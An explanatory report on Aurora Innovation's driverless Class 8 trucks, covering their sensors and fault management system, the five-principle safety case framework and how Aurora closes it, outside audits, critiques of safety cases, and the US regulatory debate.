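# Aurora's safety case and fault management for driverless trucks

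## Background on driverless trucks and safety cases

Aurora Innovation is a Pittsburgh company that develops self-driving technology for heavy trucks. Its product, the Aurora Driver, consists of the sensors, computers, software and data services that drive a truck in place of a person. Aurora (2025) announced that it had begun hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a human driver in spring 2025, after completing a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the trucks are acceptably safe for that work. Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the company offered ten routes within Texas and between Texas and Phoenix, and planned a fleet of 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year.

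US law did not require any federal agency to approve the safety case before the trucks began operating. It is hard for outsiders to judge how well the evidence supports the safety case, because most of the public information comes from Aurora.

### The Aurora Driver

The system detects its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, according to Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025). Cameras pick up lane markings, the text of signs and the color of traffic lights. Radar sends out radio waves and measures their reflections, and it works well in the rain and fog that hamper the other sensors. Lidar measures distances with laser light, which adds depth to the flat images from the cameras.

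Aurora uses two kinds of lidar. The conventional kind emits short pulses and times their return to locate objects at short and medium range. FirstLight, Aurora's own design, emits a continuous beam whose frequency rises and falls. Comparing the returning light with the outgoing beam gives both an object's distance and the speed at which it is approaching or receding. Aurora puts FirstLight's range at more than 450 meters, a distance that a truck at 65 miles per hour covers in about 15 seconds. It says that at highway speed FirstLight detects objects nearly nine seconds earlier than conventional lidar. For the second-generation trucks that Aurora unveiled in July 2026, Transport Topics gives a range of up to a kilometer, which is also the company's own figure.

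On-board computers use the sensor data to drive the truck. Perception software, much of it machine-learned, finds and tracks vehicles, people and objects. Localization software locates the truck on the Aurora Atlas, a map that is far more detailed than an ordinary navigation map and includes the positions of traffic lights and the speed limits. Planning software chooses a path, and control software follows it by steering, accelerating and braking. Aurora also staffs a command center whenever its trucks are on the road. Remote assistance specialists there can view a truck's sensor feeds and send it guidance, for example about an unusual road closure, but they cannot steer or brake it.

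### Level 4 and the operational design domain

The standards body SAE International publishes a scale of driving automation from 0 to 5. According to slides by Aurora (2026), a Level 4 vehicle can perform all driving functions under certain conditions, and a Level 5 vehicle can do so under all conditions. The Aurora Driver is a Level 4 system. Unlike a Level 3 system, a Level 4 system does not need a person ready to take over when it requests, so it must be able to bring the vehicle to a safe stop itself.

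The "certain conditions" are the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances in which the system is designed to drive. For 2025, Aurora listed public roads in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona with speed limits from 25 to 75 miles per hour, by day and night, in dense traffic, through work zones with cones and barriers, and in light to medium rain. The limits for driverless trips were tighter at launch. They allowed sustained winds up to 25 miles per hour and gusts up to 35, and Aurora planned to add trips in inclement weather later that year.

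The software enforces part of this boundary by blocking autonomous driving outside the ODD and restricting routes by road type, road speed and traffic signal type. These restrictions can never cover every condition, so the system also relies on triggers that detect when conditions change, and it often responds by stopping the truck and alerting a remote specialist.

### Faults, stops and two kinds of safety

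A fault is an impairment of any part of the truck or the self-driving system, such as a lost sensor, a software error or a blown tire. If a fault makes it unsafe to continue, the truck performs a minimal risk maneuver, which means driving to a stop at reasonably low risk. The stopped state is called the minimal risk condition, for example standing on the shoulder out of traffic. Some risk remains, because a truck parked beside fast traffic is still a hazard. Aurora uses the same response when nothing has broken but conditions have moved outside the ODD, as when a truck pulls over to wait out a storm.

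Engineers treat component failures separately from failures of ability. Functional safety means safety when components fail or malfunction, and ISO 26262 is the international standard for it in road vehicles. For a lidar that loses power at 65 miles per hour, engineers ask how the system will notice the loss, how dangerous the loss is, and what equipment remains to stop the truck. Aurora's process starts with the hazards a malfunction could cause at the level of the whole vehicle and derives safety goals and requirements from them.

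Suppose the lidar accurately measures a strip of tire tread in the lane, but the software classifies the tread as a drifting plastic bag and the truck does not slow down. A component health check would find nothing wrong. Engineers call this problem safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), where a system's abilities fall short even though every part works as designed. The standard for SOTIF is ISO 21448.

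The two problems call for different evidence. An engineer can list the components of a truck, disconnect each in turn and watch what happens. Nobody can list every object and situation on a highway. Aurora's SOTIF analysis therefore sorts driving scenarios by whether its engineers know about them and whether the system handles them safely, and the company gives an example of each combination:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
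|---|---|---|
| Known | Passing a disabled vehicle on the shoulder | Driving on icy roads, which Aurora avoids by not sending trucks out |
| Unknown | A helicopter landing on the highway, which Aurora expects the system to track as a generic object | An oversized load such as windmill blades, if no developer had ever thought of one |

The last example is only an illustration, because Aurora's trucks have since encountered oversized loads, and any danger a developer can name is already known. Developers look for unknown dangerous scenarios through analysis, simulation and testing, then either improve the system or keep trucks away from the scenarios they find. Aurora acknowledges that undiscovered scenarios contribute to the remaining risk.

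### Why a heavy truck is a harder case than a car

Aurora's launch vehicles are Class 8 trucks, the heaviest category on US roads. Federal law generally allows a loaded truck to weigh up to 80,000 pounds on interstate highways, about twenty times the weight of an ordinary car. To stop from the same speed, a truck at that limit must shed about twenty times as much energy through its brakes. Aurora says its trucks cruise at 65 miles per hour and go up to 75 when merging or overtaking.

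The trailer makes an emergency even harder to handle. It pivots behind the tractor, so braking or swerving that would be harmless in a car can make it swing out of line. A tractor and trailer also need far more room to pull over, so many places where a car could stop are too short or too narrow.

Once a driverless truck has stopped, it has nobody on board to help. A human driver could inspect a tire and speak to a police officer, and a passenger in a driverless taxi could at least report what happened. If a driverless truck blows a tire, the company must send someone out, as Transport Topics reports Aurora does, and the truck may have to stay where it stopped until that person arrives.

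The truck's task is easier in some respects. Aurora places its terminals outside dense urban areas so that its trucks drive only short distances off the highway, and pedestrians are rare on the highway. But because pedestrians are rare, engineers also have less road data on how the system responds to them.

### What a safety case is

A safety case starts from a broad claim and breaks it into narrower ones until each is specific enough for evidence to support it. The example below combines a subclaim from Aurora's *Welcome to Safety Case 101* (2022) with one from *Assurance Through Safety Cases* (Beuse and Lieu, 2023), a paper Aurora submitted to a vehicle-safety conference.

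- **Top claim:** Aurora's self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads.
  - **Subclaim:** Aurora can sufficiently maintain and service the vehicles.
    - *Evidence:* maintenance requirements, procedures and guidelines.
  - **Subclaim:** Aurora continually reviews the prevailing industry standards and documents how it adheres to them.
    - *Evidence:* a process for surveying new standards, a library of the relevant ones, and records of how Aurora conforms to each.

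A real safety case has many more layers, and Beuse and Lieu expect it to include hundreds of pieces of evidence. They argue that the method is useful because a test result means little until someone states which claim it supports, and every claim needs evidence to mean anything. Laying out both the claims and the evidence makes gaps easier to find, but the evidence itself may still be weak. For example, a written maintenance procedure shows that Aurora has a procedure, but Aurora would need other evidence, such as inspection records, to show that mechanics follow it.

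The term "acceptably safe" also leaves room for judgment. Aurora explains it by comparison with the risks people accept in everyday life, even with precautions such as anti-slip shower surfaces and seat belts. In this explanation, Aurora gives no number, such as a maximum rate of crashes per million miles, that an outsider could use to check the claim.

The claims a safety case must support depend on how the truck is used. If a sensor fails with a trained operator on board, the operator can take over and stop the truck, so the safety case rests partly on claims about how Aurora hires and trains operators. Without an operator, those claims no longer apply, and Aurora must instead show that the truck can respond safely to the failure by itself. Aurora keeps its full set of claims, grouped under five principles, in a Safety Case Framework and selects the ones that apply to a particular truck,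 route and mode of operation.

### Origins of the practice and the position in US law

Other dangerous industries used safety cases long before self-driving developers did. The timeline in Aurora's *An Overview of the Safety Case Framework* (2021) begins with offshore oil. In 1988 explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a production platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended in 1990 that the operator of each installation submit a safety case to the regulator. British defense standards followed in the mid-1990s, and Beuse and Lieu take their definition of a safety case from one of them. The timeline also lists aviation from 1995, a European rail standard from 2003, medical devices from 2010 and international nuclear guidance from 2012. For autonomous vehicles the main document is UL 4600, a voluntary standard from 2020 for assessing how thorough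 a safety case is. The standard left out road tests with a human supervisor on board, so Aurora wrote its own claims for those.

Under the system that Cullen proposed, a North Sea operator submits its safety case to a regulator, which can object to it. Aurora faces no equivalent review in the United States. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle standards with test procedures and pass/fail criteria, and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration oversees how trucking companies operate. The vehicle standards apply to driverless trucks as they do to other trucks, and Aurora installs its system on trucks that their manufacturers have already certified. But none of those standards covers how well a self-driving system must drive. Beuse and Lieu write that the developer is responsible for defining safety as well as ensuring it. The ISO standards and UL 4600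 are voluntary, and Aurora reports that it assessed its conformance to a number of such standards internally.

Federal rules for autonomous vehicles may change. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said in an interview that the agency wants to identify the driving abilities an autonomous vehicle should have and tests to measure them (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). The agency planned to start by asking for public comment and aimed to finish before the end of President Trump's current term. Congress has considered a different route, the SELF DRIVE Act, which would require manufacturers to develop a safety case and make it available to regulators (Sidley, *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*). In June 2026 the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) called it the leading bill on autonomous vehicles in that Congress,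 but the House committee in charge of vehicle standards had so far passed no legislation with major provisions on them.

Beuse and Lieu had argued against such a mandate in 2023. They feared that a legal requirement would turn self-examination into routine compliance, and urged companies to share their safety cases voluntarily. The concern is reasonable, since a company that writes for an inspector may stop looking for its own mistakes. However, voluntary disclosure lets each developer choose which parts of the argument and how much of the evidence outsiders can read.

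## The published argument and how Aurora judges it complete

Aurora published the upper levels of its argument in August 2021. In the announcement, Aurora (2021) explained why it would not try to prove safety simply by driving more miles. It quoted the research organization RAND's estimate that autonomous vehicles would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Existing fleets would take decades or even centuries to drive that far, and would have to start again after any change to the software or hardware.

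A safety case also lets Aurora draw on test results, peer reviews and audits, and gives its engineers a list of what they still need to show. Nat Beuse, then the company's vice president of safety, compared the work to climbing a mountain of unknown height. He said in Axios' *Aurora offers an open book test for self-driving cars* that the safety case gives Aurora the height and the number of steps to the top.

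### The five principles

Five branches, which Aurora calls principles, support the top claim that its vehicles are acceptably safe. Beuse (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, a talk at MIT, counted 460 claims in all:

| Principle | What Aurora claims | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 Proficient | The vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation | 239 | 52% |
| G2 Fail-Safe | The vehicle is acceptably safe in the presence of faults and failures | 45 | 10% |
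| G3 Continuously Improving | Aurora evaluates and corrects every identified safety issue that poses an unreasonable risk | 57 | 12% |
| G4 Resilient | The vehicle is acceptably safe under foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events | 79 | 17% |
| G5 Trustworthy | The company is trustworthy | 40 | 9% |

Proficient is the largest branch because it covers legal compliance and most of the engineering work, from writing requirements to testing. Resilient covers collisions, misuse, malicious insiders and cyberattacks.

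The 2021 text, which 电子技术应用's *Aurora自动驾驶安全案例框架* (2021) reprints in English and Chinese, includes short notes on the strategy behind some of the branches. According to the note on Trustworthy, the fifth branch, a sound organization and verifiable communication with outsiders make the claims under the other four principles more likely to be accurate. Much of that branch is therefore about whether to believe the evidence, and little of it is about the truck itself.

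About a tenth of the claims are about faults, but that share is a poor guide to the importance of faults, because a claim that Aurora trains its supply-chain staff counts as much as a claim that its trucks can reliably pull over. In the 2021 text, 46 claims under Proficient cover only whether nine functions, such as software engineering and supply chain, have suitable processes and follow them. Some work on faults also appears outside Fail-Safe. For example, Proficient includes a claim that Aurora has ranked all the fault-based hazards it has identified.

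Aurora inherited much of this structure from Uber's self-driving unit, which it acquired in January 2021. The unit published its Safety Case Framework in July 2019, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. Three weeks earlier, Kenner (2019) had presented the same five principles on Uber's behalf in *Consensus Safety Measurement Methodologies for ADS-equipped Vehicles Workshop*. Beuse had helped establish a new approach to safety at Uber after one of its self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, Axios reports.

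### The branch on faults

The Fail-Safe branch is short enough to follow to its lowest public level. In slightly simplified wording, the 2021 version reads:

- **G2:** The vehicle is acceptably safe in the presence of faults and failures.
  - **G2.1.1:** The system's failure rate is reasonably low.
    - **G2.1.1.1:** Unplanned minimal risk maneuvers are sufficiently infrequent.
    - **G2.1.1.2:** The design lets the vehicle's systems operate robustly in their ODD.
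    - **G2.1.1.3:** Aurora tests the vehicle against industry standards and best practices for reliability.
    - **G2.1.1.4:** Aurora systematically tracks the faults and failure modes it has identified.
  - **G2.1.2:** The effectiveness of fault mitigation is acceptably high.
    - **G2.1.2.1:** The system detects faults and activates a response at an acceptably high rate.
      - **G2.1.2.1.1:** Diagnostic coverage is acceptably high.
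      - **G2.1.2.1.2:** The Fault Management System detects faults dependably.
    - **G2.1.2.2:** The selected response reduces the risk to acceptable levels.
      - **G2.1.2.2.1:** The system enters the specified response state within the applicable time.
      - **G2.1.2.2.2:** The truck reliably carries out a minimal risk maneuver when the system triggers one.
      - **G2.1.2.2.3:** The maneuver is reasonably low in risk.
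      - **G2.1.2.2.4:** The risk is not unreasonable when the truck performs the maneuver with a fault present.

The Aurora Driver's Fault Management System monitors health checks and selects a response. Diagnostic coverage is the share of possible faults that those checks can detect.

The strategy is to make faults rare and to handle the rest well. Let *f* be the number of serious faults per mile, *d* the share of them that the system detects and responds to, and *e* the share of those responses that reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The rate of badly handled faults is then *f* × (1 − *d* × *e*). G2.1.1 is about *f*, G2.1.2.1 about *d*, and G2.1.2.2 about *e*.

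Suppose, for illustration, that a truck has one serious fault every 10,000 miles. If *d* and *e* are both 99%, it mishandles a fault about once every 500,000 miles. If both are 99.9%, it does so about once every 5 million miles. An engineer could call either pair of values "acceptably high", despite the tenfold difference in results. None of the 14 claims under G2 contains a number, so a reader cannot tell how good Aurora requires the system to be.

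The lower levels presumably contain more precise claims. Beuse counted 45 claims under Fail-Safe in 2024, about 30 more than in the 2021 text, so Aurora either kept the extra claims below the published levels or added them later.

### Tailoring the claims to a truck and its use

Aurora uses "tailoring" to mean selecting the claims that apply to a particular truck and use. According to Aurora (2022), the safety case for autonomous driving on public roads had about 200 claims with an operator behind the wheel, almost 500 without one, and about 550 if a customer owned and operated the driverless vehicles.

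Some claims in the framework no longer apply once there is no operator. Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021) gives the example that only qualified vehicle operators have access to vehicles and their keys. Aurora also adds claims, and Beuse and Lieu give the example that the truck can perform a minimal risk maneuver by itself. The rise from 200 claims to almost 500 gives a rough idea of how much a human operator contributes to the safety of a test truck.

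Beuse gave a total of 460 claims in 2024, fewer than the 550 that Aurora gave for customer-operated vehicles in 2022. Aurora may have merged or removed claims in between, or Beuse may have counted only the claims in a single tailored case.

Tailoring can also make an incomplete safety case look complete. If engineers wrongly decide that a claim does not apply, nobody collects evidence for it. An outside reviewer would therefore need to see which claims the engineers excluded and why.

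### How Aurora closes a claim

Once Aurora has selected the claims, it assigns each one to a team. Beuse and Lieu recommend giving every claim a single owner responsible for getting the evidence finished. Choosing an owner is hard when hardware, software and product staff work on the same claim and it is unclear which department should oversee the work.

The team then gathers two kinds of evidence, both of which Aurora considers necessary. Product evidence includes technical specifications, test plans and test results. Process evidence shows that people produced the product evidence systematically, with enough rigor, review and independence. For the claim that the system responds to a fault in time, product evidence could be a time limit for each fault and measurements from tests. Process evidence could be an audit confirming that the testers used the right software version and recorded failed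 runs as well as successful ones.

Some of the evidence comes from teams outside engineering. For the safety case with an operator aboard, Aurora reports that its operations teams supplied training and incident response procedures, and that its government relations team developed processes for collecting and reporting data.

When a team is confident in its evidence for a claim, Aurora assesses whether the evidence is sufficient to support the claim in that safety case. In its public accounts, Aurora does not identify the assessors or explain how independent they are of the team.

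If a requirement passes its tests, Aurora updates the evidence for the corresponding claim and closes the claim. If the requirement fails, staff identify the resulting risk, and the company can resolve it, reduce it, or have its Safety Review Board accept it. A safety case can therefore be closed even if the truck failed some tests.

The Safety Review Board consists of the heads of departments such as software, hardware and operations, and it supports the chief executive, who is ultimately accountable for safety. Each quarter the board receives a report on the status of the safety cases, including their assumptions, limitations and open findings. It can approve planned operations, with or without conditions or restrictions, or postpone them. It also holds a Global Risk Review of all outstanding risks. Reviewing them together is important because risks that each seem tolerable could add up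 to an intolerable one.

The board has an obvious weakness as a judge because its members run the departments that produce much of the evidence. They know the system well but also have an interest in launching it on time. Aurora's release process considers business and legal risks alongside safety. Aurora's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2022) contains a public pledge not to launch its trucking product until the driverless safety case was complete. The pledge only partly constrains the company, since the same board decides which remaining risks are acceptable, and that decision affects when the case counts as complete.

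No vehicle is perfectly safe, so accepting some risk is unavoidable. To judge the 2025 launch, an outsider would want to know how many risks the board accepted, how serious they were and why it accepted them. Aurora's Driverless Safety Report describes the procedure but does not list the accepted risks. The report also dates from March 2025, when Aurora was still "on the verge" of closing the case for the Dallas–Houston route.

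Aurora has to keep a safety case closed after launch. New routes, software and vehicle equipment can all undermine old evidence, so Aurora repeats the process for each release. *Guiding the Industry* (Beuse, 2025) states that the company had closed safety cases for multiple product releases by October 2025.

Between releases, Aurora tracks what it calls safety performance indicators, which are measurements that may signal rising risk, such as the frequency of hard braking. A single hard stop may be the right response to a surprise, but Aurora investigates the cause if hard stops become more frequent. The indicators are also evidence for many of the claims.

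### The readiness measure

Aurora summarized its progress before launch in a single percentage, the Autonomy Readiness Measure. Beuse put it at 93% in mid-January 2024 and presented it as progress toward closing the Dallas–Houston safety case.

If every claim had counted equally, the remaining 7% would have been about 32 of the 460 claims, more than two-thirds the number in the whole Fail-Safe branch. Beuse's slides do not explain how the company weighted the claims, so the true number could have been higher or lower.

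A percentage also doesn't show which claims are still open. A truck could be at 93% because some training records are missing, or because nobody has yet shown that it can stop safely after losing a computer. These situations would call for very different decisions. Aurora took about 15 months to get from 93% to its driverless launch in April 2025, which suggests the remaining work was slow or difficult, though the figures alone don't show why.

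The measure also cannot show whether 100% would be safe enough. It tracks how much of its own list Aurora has completed, so its usefulness depends on the quality of the list and the standard of evidence for each item.

### What Aurora has made public

Aurora describes its online framework as the top four levels of its claims and marks the page as updated in January 2023. The company has not released the evidence, the thresholds for words such as "sufficiently" and "acceptably", or an overall number for "acceptably safe". Some thresholds apparently exist, since one claim under Proficient is that potentially harmful events occur less often than a target, but the published text does not include it.

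*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a paper on structuring safety arguments for automated vehicles, observes that Aurora designed the published version of its safety argument for communication with outsiders and provided no evidence for the claims. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) considers it essential to break every goal down into tangible, measurable indicators. The public part of Aurora's argument does not reach that level of detail.

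This is also less than Aurora seemed to offer in 2021, when, according to Axios, the company argued for publicly sharing its claims with detailed evidence for each. In 2023 Beuse and Lieu made the more modest proposal of a comprehensive report that would explain the argument and put the evidence in context, so readers would not have to work through hundreds or thousands of documents. The Driverless Safety Report does some of this. It follows the five principles but does not present the evidence claim by claim.

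Aurora may have good reasons to withhold part of the material. Detailed test results could help competitors, and a full account of the cybersecurity defenses could help attackers. Aurora could still publish a few key thresholds, such as the required rate of successful fault detection.

Outsiders can check a published framework for missing topics even without evidence. *Experimental Conformance Evaluation on UBER ATG Safety Case Framework with ANSI/UL 4600* (Taguchi and Ishikawa, 2021) compared Uber's earlier framework with the voluntary standard for autonomous vehicle safety cases. Hunter (2019) criticized Uber's framework in *Uber Advanced Technologies Group publishes its "Safety Case Framework"*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers. Uber had treated over-the-air software updates as a way to shorten the duration of cyber vulnerabilities, but Hunter pointed out that updates can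 themselves threaten safety. Hunter also criticized the lack of supporting strategy and context. Aurora's version includes strategy notes for some branches.

### Outside review at Aurora and Torc

One claim in Aurora's framework is that the company provides appropriate, verifiable evidence of safety and performance to outsiders. The published subclaims require only that Aurora communicate through several channels, publish a framework, issue credible periodic reports and maintain verifiable evidence that it can comply with applicable rules. Aurora could satisfy all four without giving anyone outside the company the results that support a claim about faults.

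Another claim is that Aurora undergoes independent review and audit. The main public example is an audit that Aurora commissioned in June 2024 from TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company. Over two months, the auditors reviewed documents and interviewed the chief executive, the leaders of the safety organization and a random selection of employees. According to Aurora, they concluded that the company went beyond industry guidance and that its safety management system was effective.

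A safety management system is the policies and procedures that a company uses to find, report and control risks. Aurora's system protects employees from punishment for reporting safety concerns, and any employee can report a problem that might justify grounding the fleet. The audit supports claims about these policies and procedures. It did not examine whether the evidence in the driverless safety case was strong enough to justify removing the operator, and it took place well before Aurora closed that case. The auditors also measured Aurora against guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group in which Aurora is active.

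Aurora also set up a Safety Advisory Board in 2021. The five members listed in 2025 include Adrian Lund, a former president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, and Jeff Runge, a former head of NHTSA. They meet with the company every month and have ridden in its vehicles. Their experience makes them useful critics, but they only advise, and the internal Safety Review Board decides whether to launch.

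Torc, which is developing self-driving trucks based on the Freightliner Cascadia, plans a more direct check. It engages a third party to assess the safety case's framework, its argument, and the quality and adequacy of the evidence for each claim. The third party must endorse the safety case before Torc deploys trucks without drivers. Torc's chief safety officer, Steve Kenner, presented the five principles for Uber in 2019. Torc and Aurora therefore both have links to Uber, but they arrange outside review differently.

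Torc's plan would cover a question that the TÜV SÜD audit did not address, but it would leave some doubts about independence. Torc chooses the third party, and it lists the safety company Edge Case Research among the outside organizations it works with. Torc is also the first announced commercial partner for Edge Case's safety software, so if Edge Case were the assessor, it would be judging one of its own customers. Unless Torc publishes the assessment, the public would know only that someone had approved the safety case.

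### Objections to safety cases

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents in complex systems, has argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. Engineers asked to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it is not. She would have them try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

The best-known example of the danger is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, a Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, even though the aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. An outside company acting as independent adviser on the safety case failed to catch its defects.

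Defenders of the method can reply that a safety case does not have to work this way. Its claims are explicit, so a skeptic can challenge them one at a time. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) builds on Assurance 2.0, a newer method in which the people writing a safety case record reasons a claim might be false and try to answer them. The paper also criticizes the traditional approach of assembling a safety case by hand, often as a final step in development. By then the design is hard to change, and the case's writers have a strong incentive to defend it.

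Aurora's framework includes some safeguards against confirmation bias. Its claims include that reviewers check the hazard analysis for errors and the safety requirements for gaps, and that employees can report safety concerns. Aurora also began work on the framework years before launch. These measures are reasonable, but each is also a claim that Aurora sets out to confirm. Outsiders could judge how seriously Aurora looked for contrary evidence if they could see examples of claims that failed and what changed as a result.

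Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who led the drafting of UL 4600, has long raised a related concern about developers that assess their own safety. A company may reason carefully and still set its thresholds too low, since delay costs it money while other road users bear much of the risk. Torc concedes the point, writing that "industry self-assessment isn't enough". The usual reply is that the developer understands its system better than anyone else, which is a good reason for it to write the safety case but a weaker reason for it to make the final judgment on it.

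### Whether the law should require a safety case

Beuse and Lieu argued in 2023 that a legal mandate would turn self-examination into a compliance exercise. The Nimrod's safety case lends some support to this, since it was required by rules and became largely a paperwork exercise. Disclosure can also happen without a mandate, as when Uber published its framework. Martin (2019), replying to Hunter on the same mailing list, praised Uber for this and contrasted the framework with the marketing material that other developers submitted to NHTSA. But Martin also called the step belated, and Uber took it only after the fatal crash of 2018.

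Aurora continued to favor voluntary methods in 2025. That October, Beuse promoted a new best practice that Aurora had helped the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium write. It covers the lowest-level claims in a safety case, which are the detailed, testable statements that evidence must support directly. These claims matter most for checking an argument, but Aurora has not published its own safety case down to this level. The best practice may improve how companies write such claims, but it is voluntary.

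In the subtitle of its January 2026 post *Driverless, Not Ruleless*, Aurora called 2026 the year for federal standards on autonomous vehicles. This may be consistent with the company's earlier position, because a federal standard could set driving tests that every autonomous vehicle must pass, as NHTSA's existing standards set tests for other equipment, without requiring a safety case. Aurora drew a similar distinction in 2021, when it told an audience that a completed safety case is neither a regulatory framework nor a new test procedure.

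The SELF DRIVE Act would impose the kind of mandate that Beuse and Lieu opposed in 2023. Regulators could then see the thresholds and evidence that Aurora keeps private, but this access would not amount to approval. Unless NHTSA had enough specialists to examine the arguments and was willing to act when it found a weak one, the mandate could produce the routine compliance that Beuse and Lieu feared.

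## Design evidence on fault detection and redundancy

Aurora claims in its safety case that its trucks detect faults and start a response at an acceptably high rate. The design behind this claim is partly public, in Aurora's safety reports and patents and in announcements by its truck makers and suppliers. These documents show what the engineers intended, and outsiders can check them for gaps, such as a critical part without a backup, but they do not show how often the design works.

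### From a hazard to a safety goal

Aurora defines a hazard as a potential source of harm that is observable at the level of the whole vehicle. If a circuit board dies and the truck drifts out of its lane, the drift is the hazard and the dead board is its cause. This definition keeps the list of hazards manageable, because thousands of component failures lead to a few kinds of dangerous behavior, such as unintended steering or lost braking.

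Engineers then rate each hazard in a hazard analysis and risk assessment. Under ISO 26262, the ratings cover how badly people could be hurt, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would matter, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. Together they determine how rigorously engineers must develop the parts involved. Removing the driver mainly affects the last rating. A driver can counter some malfunctions by braking or steering, but if the cab is empty, only other road users can avoid the harm. Aurora has not published its ratings.

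For example, a safety goal based on these hazards might be that the truck never leaves its lane unintentionally. A testable requirement under that goal might be that a second steering motor takes over within a fifth of a second if the first stops responding. At 65 miles per hour, the truck would travel about 19 feet in that time.

According to Aurora, the process covers electronic and mechanical failures, calibration errors, environmental effects and failures of the safety mechanisms. The safety mechanisms belong on the list because a broken monitor can leave a truck driving with an undetected fault.

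### From a failed check to a response

The Fault Management System (FMS) maintains a virtual checklist of health checks across the truck. Each check covers a precondition for normal driving, such as a particular sensor delivering data. Components continuously report their checks to one another, and the system records when an item changes from checked to unchecked, which signals a fault. If the truck has not yet set off, the FMS can block autonomous driving. If the truck is already moving, the FMS determines how much the fault impairs safe driving and selects a response.

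Aurora's *Capability spotlight* (2022) lists continuing at reduced speed and pulling over to the shoulder as two example responses. It also describes a test in which an operator cut off the data from the front center lidar. The FMS traced the problem to that sensor and classified its loss as a potentially critical safety risk, and the truck pulled over.

Aurora says that the FMS maps each failed item to a predetermined response, but also that the response depends on the state of the entire system, and these descriptions are hard to reconcile. Predetermined responses are easier to test because engineers know in advance what the truck should do. Combinations of faults are much harder, since a checklist of 1,000 items has almost 500,000 possible pairs, far too many for engineers to write a response to each by hand.

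Aurora has not published the rule it uses to choose a response when several items fail at once. If the truck always followed the most cautious response that any fault requires, that response could depend on equipment the truck has lost. For example, one fault might require an immediate move to the right shoulder when another has disabled the sensors that cover the right side.

False alarms are another difficulty, because a needless stop beside fast traffic is itself a risk. Suppose a truck runs 1,000 checks, and each gives a false alarm once in a million hours. The truck would then have one false alarm every 1,000 hours, and a fleet of 200 such trucks, each driving 20 hours a day, would have four a day. Engineers can make the checks less sensitive, but the trucks will then miss more real faults.

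Before the driverless launch, human operators covered for gaps in Aurora's fault management system (FMS). At the end of 2022, Aurora still handled faults by alerting the operator with sounds and visual cues, including when the Aurora Driver stopped sending data to the truck. James (2022), in *Aurora successfully demonstrates AV fault management system*, quotes the company's view that the FMS laid the groundwork for driving without operators, chase vehicles or remote human fallback. Aurora also planned for the FMS to detect more kinds of faults, but it has not published a list of those it could detect at launch.

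### A blown tire and a dirty sensor

Aurora outlines the response to a tire blowout in its 2025 report. The truck first has to detect the damaged tire, but the report does not name the sensors involved. Pressure sensors are the usual method, but they cover only the tires that have them, and a tractor may pull many different trailers. The tire's position also matters because a blown front tire can pull the truck to one side and weaken its steering, whereas if one tire in a pair blows, the other can carry the load for a while.

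The FMS then checks the rest of the system. Flying tread could have torn an air line or broken a camera, which would change what the truck can safely do. If the steering, brakes and remaining sensors pass, the planner plots a path and the truck pulls over "if, when, and how it is safe to do so".

Unlike a blown tire, a dirty sensor is a problem the truck can sometimes fix while driving. The perception system constantly assesses the range and quality of each sensor's signal, so it can detect a film of mud even while the sensor is still sending data. Nozzles then clean the lens with high-pressure air and washer fluid, which Aurora says takes a fraction of a second. If cleaning is not enough, the truck slows down or pulls over and alerts a remote assistance specialist.

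Bad weather can reduce the range of every camera and lidar on the truck at once, so extra ones help less than they would if each lost range independently. Lens cleaning, which removes dirt, doesn't restore range lost to fog. Radar is a better backup in these conditions.

The FMS also handles some cyberattacks. Aurora has built its attack detection software into the fault handling process, so a serious alert triggers an FMS response just as a broken part would, and engineers can reuse responses they have already tested. However, an attacker who could fake alerts might stop one truck or many at once. Aurora says it uses "trusted signaling" for the FMS, which presumably lets the system reject forged messages. Real attacks are also a problem because the computer under attack may be the one that has to drive the truck to the shoulder.

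### Duplicate systems and the truck maker's part

Unlike many machines, a truck at highway speed cannot fail safely by switching off, because something still has to steer and brake it. Engineers call a system fail-operational if it keeps working after a fault, and duplication is the usual way to achieve this.

Aurora's 2025 report lists seven redundant systems: steering, braking, power management, motion management, energy storage, communication and computing. Volvo Group's *The Volvo VNL Autonomous* (2024) gives the same seven for the truck that Volvo developed to work with the Aurora Driver. Volvo Trucks' *inside the future of freight* explains what most of the duplicates are:

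| System | What Volvo duplicates |
|---|---|
| Steering | Two complete steering systems with independent power |
| Braking | Independent channels for braking commands, each with its own power source |
| Power and energy storage | Two power sources in separate parts of the truck |
| Motion management | The coordination of steering, brakes and other actuators |
| Communication | Two channels for exchanging data with roadside infrastructure and other vehicles |
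| Lights | Some of the brake and hazard lights |

Volvo Group states that the Aurora Driver has dual computers. These details may not apply to the trucks that began driverless service in 2025, which were Peterbilts made by PACCAR. For those trucks, Aurora (2025) published only a list of redundant systems, which also includes sensing, controls and cooling. Redundant cooling is sensible because two computers that share one cooling system could overheat together.

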